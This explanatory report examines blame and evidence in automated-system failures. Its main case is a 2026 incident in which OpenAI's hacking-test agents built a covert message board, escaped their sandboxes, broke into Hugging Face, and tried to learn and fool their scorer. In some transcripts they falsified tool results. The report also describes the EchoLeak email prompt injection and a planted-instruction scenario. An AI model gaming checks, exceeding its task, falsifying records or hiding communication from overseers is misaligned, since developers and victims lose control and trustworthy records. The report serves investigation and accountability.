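An operator is easiest to blame when a rule already makes her responsible. The subpostmasters' contract and the regulation on pilots both identified the responsible person in advance, so an accuser had much less to prove. The blame also tends to stay with the operator if her employer controls the records that might clear her. Vasquez was better protected in this respect than Misra because an independent board obtained the car's data and published what the software had done.

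People tend to suspect the machine when it is new and controversial and no particular operator has been identified, as in Minab. The suspicion seldom lasts, because no forum can do much to a machine. It either fades or becomes an accusation against whoever built, bought or used the system. Organizations can sometimes benefit from blaming either the machine or a person. Blaming the AI would spare the commanders who approved the strike in Minab, while blaming human error protects the reputation of the tools. The speed of AI-assisted targeting may also make it harder to blame the people who approve each strike. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control when there is so little time to intervene.

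Firms are most exposed to blame when there is no human operator. Arizona prosecuted the safety driver in Uber's test car, whereas Cruise, whose taxi had nobody inside, paid the penalties itself, though for what it told regulators and not for the crash. Firms also find it harder to blame operators when outsiders can compare cases, because an error that recurs among careful users of the same software is hard to attribute to carelessness. This is why the six Therac-25 accidents were much more persuasive together than individually, as were the 555 claims against the Post Office.

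This evidence comes from a few famous cases, and a sample of ordinary accidents might look quite different. It also doesn't show that companies keep people in the loop in order to blame them. Elish allows that a moral crumple zone can form by accident, and the Post Office wrote the liability clause in its contract before Horizon existed. The clause was reasonable when subpostmasters kept their own accounts on paper and could check them. The Post Office later took away their ability to check the accounts without changing the clause.

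## Why do the accounts of the OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in differ?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and they had no human operator who could be blamed. Several organizations have since explained the break-in, and they disagree about its main cause. Some point to what the models had learned to do, and others to what OpenAI's managers let happen.

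The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can exploit known flaws in software. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. But all of them could install software through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents used this store to leave each other messages and then to get out of their sandboxes.

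### From the first note to the last checkpoint

OpenAI's investigators later pieced together most of this sequence.

| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the earliest case OpenAI has found |
| May 12–13 | An agent leaves a note asking for a missing file; others find such notes and start adding their own |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and going online without permission |
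| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent traffic knocks Artifactory out; responders discover that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
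| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online |
| July 11–12 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | Agents break further into OpenAI's own research systems; an alert leads responders to start ending the ExploitGym runs |
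| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and says so publicly |
| July 23–25 | OpenAI shuts down the main model's family, then stops all training and use of the main model |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one last checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from the same family |

The advice of June 27 is the hardest step to explain. By then, responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into the rest of the network. OpenAI does not say who gave the advice, who received it or why stopping seemed unnecessary. It does say that when the tests were about to restart, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Responders could have known this while leaders did not, since one team's discovery in a large company often fails to reach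 another team's managers. As a result, OpenAI repaired the software and restarted the tests before those leaders understood what the agents had been doing with it.

The two companies then took several days to realize they were investigating the same event. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation.

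### Four accounts

OpenAI's account covers the longest period. In July, a spokesperson promised "a technical report of our learnings for everyone", according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI published the report on August 26, after investigating with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. The report focuses on technical lessons and planned fixes. OpenAI is separately reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents. It concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

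METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its findings on the same day. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, had spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why.

Hugging Face wrote its account as the victim of the break-in. It first said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, and later published a technical timeline. Hugging Face could learn from its own servers what an intruder had done there, but not the agents' reasoning or the warnings OpenAI had received in May and June.

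The fourth account is a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) wrote *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* for the officials investigating OpenAI, who include a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They treat the break-in as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable.

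| Account | Purpose | Period and subject | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Draw technical lessons and announce fixes | April 20 to July 29: the agents' actions, security and training | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents came together in a rare way |
| Wijk and colleagues | Answer seven agreed questions about the agents | June 26 to July 13: behavior, reasoning and collaboration | Agents with impossible tasks worked together to fool the test's scorer |
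| Hugging Face | Report an attack on its systems | The intrusion itself | At first, a suspected AI agent acting on its own |
| Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues | Direct investigators toward the company | May 26 to July 29: OpenAI's decisions | Ordinary failures of management and safeguards |

The four accounts are not independent. METR worked from OpenAI's records and took some technical details from Hugging Face's timeline, OpenAI used METR's work in its own analysis, and the Princeton account relied mainly on what the other three had published. If all four agree on a fact, it may still come from a single source.

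The accounts differ in wording even where they agree on the facts. OpenAI's report says "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7", which doesn't mention a decision. METR writes that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments", and the Princeton authors write that OpenAI "chose to resume" them. None of the three versions names the person who made the decision.

### What the agents were after

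OpenAI and METR disagree most directly about why the agents broke in. According to OpenAI, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as its designers intended. METR concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

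METR's version makes sense only if the reader knows that many ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the flaw that the agent must use cannot produce the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Both figures could be correct, since a model can get the right answer to an impossible task by cheating. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

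Within hours of setting up the main board in July, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would read each agent's transcript, the full record of its run, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked so they could make their flags look honestly earned, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding clues there.

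The agents broke into another company largely to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up. As far as METR could tell, they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night.

METR's evidence about motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. When METR writes of agents "wanting" or "believing" things, this is shorthand for what they wrote and then did. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its count, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the primary motive for around 60%, and the solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

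Most of these agents seem to have been looking for both the answers and how their work was checked, so OpenAI's description is incomplete but not false. OpenAI also describes agents trying to convince the scorer that they had not cheated. The difference in emphasis affects what needs fixing. A developer can respond to agents looking for answers by removing the impossible tasks and hiding the answers better. But if agents are studying how their work is checked, the problem extends to any test they could learn to game, including safety tests. METR's finding is therefore more worrying, although it found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people.

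The simpler account has persisted. The day after METR published its findings, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarized them but still described the agents as attacking Hugging Face "to obtain the answers".

OpenAI and METR also differ on smaller facts. Both describe an agent finding Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 a.m. on July 10, but METR counts two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14. OpenAI's figure is probably better because OpenAI had fuller records and more time. OpenAI also says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so its researchers could not reconcile the two accounts.

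### How rare was it?

OpenAI attributes the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": the agents had impossible tasks, they were unusually persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. There is good evidence for all three. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, and METR found that most of the board's regular users joined the attack after it began.

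But the rest of OpenAI's report makes "unexpected" hard to accept. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had become more common as training progressed. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also become more common, and agents sometimes earned a reward for them. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't do this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and scored well. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

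OpenAI found most of this by looking back after the break-in, so its managers may not have known it in June. They could have known about the message board, because OpenAI's responders had found it. OpenAI researchers also told METR that these models had been improvising such boards since at least May.

The history of the board also connects the model's tendencies with the managers' neglect. The main model was still in training during the weeks when the first board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI says that training reinforced the use of improvised channels, and that this probably made turning Artifactory into a message board a more obvious idea to the agents in July. If that is right, leaving the first board open helped to produce agents that were quick to build another. The model's tendencies are also why the neglect was so dangerous, so an account that mentions only the model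 or only the managers is incomplete.

OpenAI's account has also changed. Its first public statement, quoted by Common Dreams, described the main model as "an even more capable prerelease model", which suggests that OpenAI planned to release it. By August, OpenAI was describing it as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. METR recorded that description as OpenAI's statement and had no mandate to check whether the model might have influenced later products indirectly, for example by generating their training data.

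OpenAI also changed its view of what kind of event the break-in was. Its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in primarily as a security issue, and later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". ("Misaligned" describes a model whose aims or methods differ from those its developers intended.) The same page calls the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has found so far. Its scale was rare, but it was easier to foresee than a freak accident because it was an extreme case of a familiar problem.

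### The argument over "rogue"

Much of the early coverage was about machines that had escaped. In NPR's headline, OpenAI blamed "AI models gone rogue", and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described a model that had escaped containment. OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions "unintended" and their behavior "misaligned", and never uses the word "rogue".

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues at Princeton object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned". They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits. They also see no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. In their view, an investigator should start with what managers knew and decided. An investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did will end up treating the break-in as a strange new phenomenon that nobody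 could have foreseen, which is the defense the company would want. They also find it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes.

Others had said something similar in July, before the detailed reports came out. The security expert Junade Ali said the cause was giving an offensive hacking agent indirect internet access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, Newport wrote that getting around restrictions and hacking into servers is just what systems built for ExploitGym do. He saw no rogue agent and thought the real issue was "OpenAI's sloppiness".

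METR's transcripts support the charge of sloppiness but not the claim that the agents were doing their job. Their instructions were to use one specific flaw in one specific target. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of those carried on anyway. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset for access, calling it social engineering, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. METR's search found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where an agent tried to.

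Calling the agents "rogue" is accurate if it means that they went beyond their instructions, but misleading if it means that nobody could stop them. On July 19, OpenAI's responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs less than six hours after the alert, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they could not have done so on June 27.

The Princeton paper is right about who should answer a forum's questions, but it is less convincing when it treats the study of model behavior as a distraction. Even if every output results from human decisions, an investigator has to find out which decisions mattered, and the agents' transcripts are some of the best evidence. Such evidence can strengthen a case against the model's managers. For example, the transcripts show that impossible tasks drove agents to explore Artifactory, which raises the question of why OpenAI kept such tasks in a test whose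 creators had warned about them.

Their timeline also makes OpenAI look somewhat worse than the evidence does. The entry for June 27 says that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. Those figures are METR's count for the later board between July 8 and 13, after OpenAI had wiped the earlier one on July 6. The mistake makes the staff who advised against stopping seem to have ignored all this activity, when most of it had not happened yet. People who know the outcome can easily make this error, as Fischhoff's students showed.

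The authors also describe "a 64-day sequence of operational failures", from the first internal sighting on May 26 to the shutdown of the last checkpoint. The sequence is 54 days long if it is counted only to July 19, when responders began ending the tests. The authors write that OpenAI "ignored" the warning in May, but OpenAI does not say what the team that noticed the activity did next. These corrections make the charge more precise but do not refute it. On June 27, responders found agents communicating secretly and moving into parts of the network where they did not belong, which was enough to justify stopping the run.

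### Seven questions in six days

The gaps in METR's account come mostly from the terms it accepted. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for production?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
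6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The question is reasonable and the answer turned out to be important, but the question draws attention to a test that outsiders designed.

METR could not examine anything else, including how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents might have done something worse. It could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or the company's own investigation and repairs either. OpenAI also set the dates, choosing June 26 as the start because agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory that day, and July 13 as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. METR could not check whether agents had gained that control before June 26.

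These terms kept OpenAI's staff almost entirely out of METR's account. The window excludes the sighting in May and the agents' deeper intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. It includes June 27, but METR's sequence of events goes from June 26 straight to the outage on July 4. OpenAI had assured the researchers that they were missing no critical steps in between. That may be true of the agents' steps, but the omitted advice to let the run continue is critical to deciding who should answer for the break-in.

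The researchers did not have access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had restricted access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. The transcripts were far too long to read, so the researchers had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyze them. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the researchers. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation".

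OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed METR to print only thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, out of more than a hundred in the private version. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Even with the redactions, METR's report conveys far more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI's does. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees.

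In a footnote, METR's researchers write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but a reader can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

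### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

METR's account also changed a good deal in the month before publication, because the researchers kept getting more data. On their first visit, at the end of July, they began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. OpenAI added about 200 more, and late on the last day it provided all 1.2 million entries from the board. The researchers submitted a draft in which they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

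The researchers asked for a broader set of transcripts, but offered to go ahead without one if they could describe the limitation in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting the data would take much longer. On a second visit in early August, the researchers tried to match messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, but could rarely find the agent's transcript among the 285 or so they had. Their next draft warned that they could be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check, estimated that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the researchers back for a fuller set.

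That set brought the total to about 1,300 and changed the researchers' account considerably. They had seen "PHASEONE" all over the message board and had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had handed out hundreds of assignments. After the second visit, the researchers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With nearly all the transcripts, they could trace assignments between agents, follow the long effort to fool the scorer, and see that some agents had falsified their own records. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during this last visit.

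How OpenAI chose the first transcripts probably explains part of the shift. Its staff had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. Such a sample makes the event look like a burglary, because it leaves out many of the agents that spent the preceding days studying the scorer. The larger set came from a search for any agent that had used the main board. The same three people reached a different understanding once the data no longer came from a search for break-ins, which fits Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel's argument that investigators find what they look for.

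A sincere early report can also understate what happened. If METR had published after its first or second visit, it would have described a smaller and less organized event.

### Was it independent?

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders and call the three researchers some of the most respected in their field. They object that OpenAI, which built the model, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". In an NTSB crash investigation, the board decides which companies may take part, whereas OpenAI chose the investigators and could have sent them home after two days.

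In the Cruise inquiry, the company's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had a more obvious conflict of interest than METR, which took no fee. But Quinn Emanuel read the staff's messages and asked them what they had known and when. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mostly about the agents and the data, and had agreed not to evaluate OpenAI's response. Quinn Emanuel's report is therefore much more useful for deciding which people should answer for what happened.

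The case for early and limited access is still strong. METR's researchers arrived ten days after the alert that exposed the break-in, while OpenAI was still investigating, and published four weeks later. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. OpenAI's report omits the number of agents involved, so without METR the public might not know that about 700 took part in the attack. METR also published findings that OpenAI had little reason to publicize, including the falsified transcripts. When METR insisted on disclosing that its data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied more.

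On the seven questions, METR's report is good evidence, and better than anything the public would otherwise have. The restrictions mostly affected which questions METR could ask, and there is no sign that they made its answers false. But METR did not review the decisions to let the June run continue and to restart in July, and people may wrongly treat its report as an independent verdict on OpenAI. OpenAI mentions the METR assessment in its own report among the steps it took in response, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that outsiders had reviewed the whole affair.

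The footnote about future invitations points to a more lasting problem. One limited investigation is better than none, but investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to go easy on every company, including those that have yet to invite them. The NTSB can risk offending an airline because it doesn't need the airline's invitation to investigate the next crash. After the six days at OpenAI, Cotra similarly argued that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

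## What records does an investigation need, and how far can they be trusted?

METR's researchers revised their account of the break-in as OpenAI gave them more transcripts, and accident investigators often do the same as they get more records. For nearly two years after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, investigators had little except floating wreckage and 24 automatic messages the plane had sent to the airline. The messages indicated that the airspeed readings had become inconsistent and the autopilot had disconnected. Investigators could not establish how the pilots had responded until 2011, when a search team recovered the two flight recorders from nearly 4,000 meters down.

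Much of a flight recorder's value comes from the rules around it. Regulators specify what it must record, so manufacturers cannot leave out data that might embarrass them. It runs on every flight, the crew cannot edit it, and a public investigator takes charge of it after a crash. But the rules do not always preserve the evidence. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring recorders that keep 25 hours.

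In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a similar device for robots and other autonomous systems. It would continuously record what the machine sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out why a robot had caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible. The Tempe crash supports their argument, because video from the car captured Elaine Herzberg crossing the road, but only the software's internal record showed why it had failed to predict her path.

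### Matching records to causes

An AI agent that handles email and documents can fail because of a sentence in a message it read or a change its developer made the week before. A recorder built for a robot would miss both causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the possible causes of an agent's failure and matches them to the records that could reveal them.

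*System factors* are the developer's choices, including the training data, the training method, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the ordinary software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions). *Contextual factors* are what the user asked for in a particular job, which tools the agent had and what information it found. *Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent handled these factors. It may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly, or carry out a sound choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues apply the term only to flaws that an observer can see in the agent's output or behavior, so it implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind. A cognitive error comes last in the chain of causes, and system or contextual factors explain why it happened.

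The records fall into three groups. Activity logs cover every input to and output from the model and each piece of software around it. System documentation covers how the developer built and changed the agent, and may come with access to the model itself. Tool information covers what each tool could do, who gave the agent access to it, and its state before and after the incident.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example gives an AI agent access to a clinic's mailbox. A clerk asks the agent to send Monday's patient list to Dr. Lee, and the list goes to a stranger.

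| Possible cause | Type | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous, because the address book had two Lees | Contextual | The clerk's exact words, and the address book as it stood that day |
| An outsider had planted instructions in an email the agent read | Contextual | The full text of everything the agent read |
| The agent could send patient data outside the hospital when its job did not require it | Contextual | The accounts and permissions it held |
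| A filter should have stopped the message but failed | System | Logs from the scaffolding |
| A recent update made the model more likely to obey instructions in emails | System | The developer's change log, and a rerun on the old and new versions |
| The agent had the right address and misread or ignored it | Cognitive | Its written reasoning and the sequence of its actions |

An investigator can start with the address the list went to. If it belongs to the wrong Lee, the most likely causes are the clerk's wording and the address book. If it appears only in an email from outside, somebody probably planted it. If it appears nowhere in what the agent read, the model may have made it up. The investigator can then rerun the job on the same version of the model, with and without the suspicious email. She should repeat each test many times, because a model can produce different outputs from identical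 inputs. If the list reliably reaches the right doctor without the email and often goes to the wrong address with it, she has good evidence that the email was a cause.

She still has to find out why the agent obeyed the email. It may have mistaken the planted instructions for the clerk's, or it may have known they came from an outsider and followed them anyway. The agent's written reasoning may show which happened, if it is accurate. The repair depends on the answer, because labeling outside text more clearly would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

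Who takes the blame can also depend on which records survive. The hospital will probably have the clerk's request, while the vendor has the filter's logs and the agent's reasoning. If the vendor deletes its records, investigators will be left mostly with evidence about the clerk. Even if her wording was ordinary, she could easily become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

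In 2025, security researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential information from the assistant without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the public information and identified a likely factor of each type: weak filtering, a malicious email in the inbox, and a model that either failed to recognize the commands as malicious or complied anyway. They could not tell which of these the model did, or whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, because the model's reasoning, the detailed logs and the design of the defenses were not public.

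This is the paper's main worked case, so the paper doesn't show how well the framework performs with full records, or whether two investigators would reach the same answer. The paper states that its categories overlap and treats them as prompts for finding repairs, which seems sensible.

A larger problem is that the framework overlooks the organization. It draws on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System but has no separate category for supervision or management, and its list of records leaves out staff messages, approvals and minutes. An investigator who collects only the machine's records will tend to find its errors and miss those made by staff and managers. In the OpenAI incident, a complete log of every agent would not show who advised on June 27 that the run need not stop, or what that person knew. The inquiry into Cruise could examine such questions because its lawyers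 read staff messages.

### The records METR received

At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had much of what the framework recommends, including complete inputs and written reasoning for about 1,300 agents, but they still had several problems with the data.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for the individual actions in between. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them by finding moments when an agent had seen the time, such as in a reply from a website, and spacing the other actions evenly between those moments. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times to check the method, and the estimates were mostly close. They are least reliable where such moments are far apart or a single action took unusually long. In one instance, an agent appeared to have falsified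 a record before the message board existed, and the researchers concluded that a wrong time or a scrambled transcript might have caused the discrepancy.

The collection was also incomplete. The researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They found it for 93. Six more seemed to come from agents in the collection, but the action was missing, and they could not trace the last message. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of roughly five percentage points either way. Part of the gap came from technical resets that erased the latest stretch of an agent's run, along with the agent's memory of it. One agent wrote in its reasoning about finding messages it did not remember sending.

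The researchers could not rule out that someone had materially altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. Agents had gained administrator control of systems that ran Artifactory, where the board was stored, on July 19, and the researchers had no transcripts from that day. They still thought such a change unlikely, and the attempts they saw agents make to delete or edit messages all failed.

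Agents had also falsified some of the evidence on purpose. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that did not come from the action shown. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to recognize. But the search missed at least one known case, and more skillful falsifications would be harder to detect, so 7% is best treated as a minimum.

Finally, METR's AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The first analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.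 A second analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

Because Sol had taken part in the attack, a second reading by a different developer's model would have reduced the risk of shared blind spots, but model readings would still have been generally unreliable.

These problems affect some of METR's findings much more than others. Hundreds of transcripts and tens of thousands of messages support the conclusion that agents cooperated in attacking Hugging Face, and no plausible error in the timestamps would overturn it. Exact percentages, the order of events a few minutes apart, and accounts of single agents are considerably less certain. Claims that something never happened, such as that no agent warned a human, are also less certain because the search could have missed cases.

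### Can both statements about tampering be true?

OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found falsified results in transcripts OpenAI supplied. METR guesses in a footnote that a grader checking how agents obtained their answers would have read the same kind of transcript. If METR is right and OpenAI's monitors also read such transcripts, the monitors would have seen false results and OpenAI's statement would be wrong.

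The two accounts are consistent if the monitors use a different log that the agents could not influence, but OpenAI does not say which log it means. Its statement about graders may be true simply because there was no transcript-reading grader for the agents to corrupt. METR understood that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not have one.

They are also consistent if "affected" means that nobody changed a log after the software wrote it. METR found no successful change of that kind in the transcripts either. But an unaltered log can still contain false information. The recorder on Flight 447 accurately stored airspeeds that were wrong because ice had blocked the tubes, and protecting the recorder from tampering would not have corrected them.

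Both statements can be true, but only if OpenAI's is read narrowly. A reader could easily take it to mean that the monitors always had an accurate picture of what the agents did, which METR's evidence gives good reason to doubt. The falsifications seem to have done little practical damage, since they were small and the preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. OpenAI could resolve the question by naming the log its monitors use and comparing it with the 96 transcripts.

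Engineers can make a log tamper-evident by linking each entry mathematically to the one before it, so that a later change breaks the chain. This doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written. To catch a false entry, an investigator needs to compare the log with a second one from a part of the system that the agent cannot reach.

OpenAI's plans would partly meet these needs. It is adding sensors to the machines that run its agents and extending automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning across training and testing. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been a great improvement, but the plans focus mostly on detecting and stopping trouble. They include no commitment to record the exact time of every action or make transcripts tamper-evident, both of which an investigator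 would need.

### When the company has the only copy

OpenAI gave METR its transcripts voluntarily, but the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* spent years trying to obtain a record that Tesla had received within minutes of the crash.

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. About three minutes later, the car sent Tesla a file containing video and other data from the crash, then deleted its own copy.

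In 2025, *The Washington Post* described the dispute over this file. The police investigator testified that a Tesla lawyer had told him he did not need a subpoena and had advised him how to word his request for data. The data he received did not include the file. He also took the car's computer to a Tesla service center, where an employee told him the data was corrupted. During the lawsuit, Tesla maintained that it did not have the file. In 2024, a hacker working with the plaintiffs' experts recovered data from the car's computer showing that the file had existed and reached Tesla. The company then found it on its own servers. Tesla denied hiding the file, and its lawyer told the jury that the company had not thought it had the data.

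Both sides then relied on the recovered evidence. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the SUV and a pedestrian but failed to warn McGee. Tesla stressed that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. In August 2025, a jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility.

Even if Tesla's explanation is accurate, the arrangement favored the company. Plaintiffs have to prove their case, so a missing record usually hurts them more than it hurts the defendant. Federal court rules let a judge tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. Plaintiffs must also know that the record existed. Here they found out because traces survived in the wrecked car and someone had the skill to read them, whereas Seema Misra had no comparable evidence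 when she asked a court to doubt Horizon.

The dispute also shows why an automatic upload is not enough. Sending the data to a server protected it from fire or a second collision, which is one purpose of a black box, but the car then deleted the only copy outside Tesla's control. Requiring the car to keep its copy, or send one to its owner, would have prevented most of the argument.

### What the law requires

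The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest legal duty to keep such records. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, and some built into regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider, meaning the developer, and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise.

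These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. On that timetable, no company has to keep logs under these articles yet.

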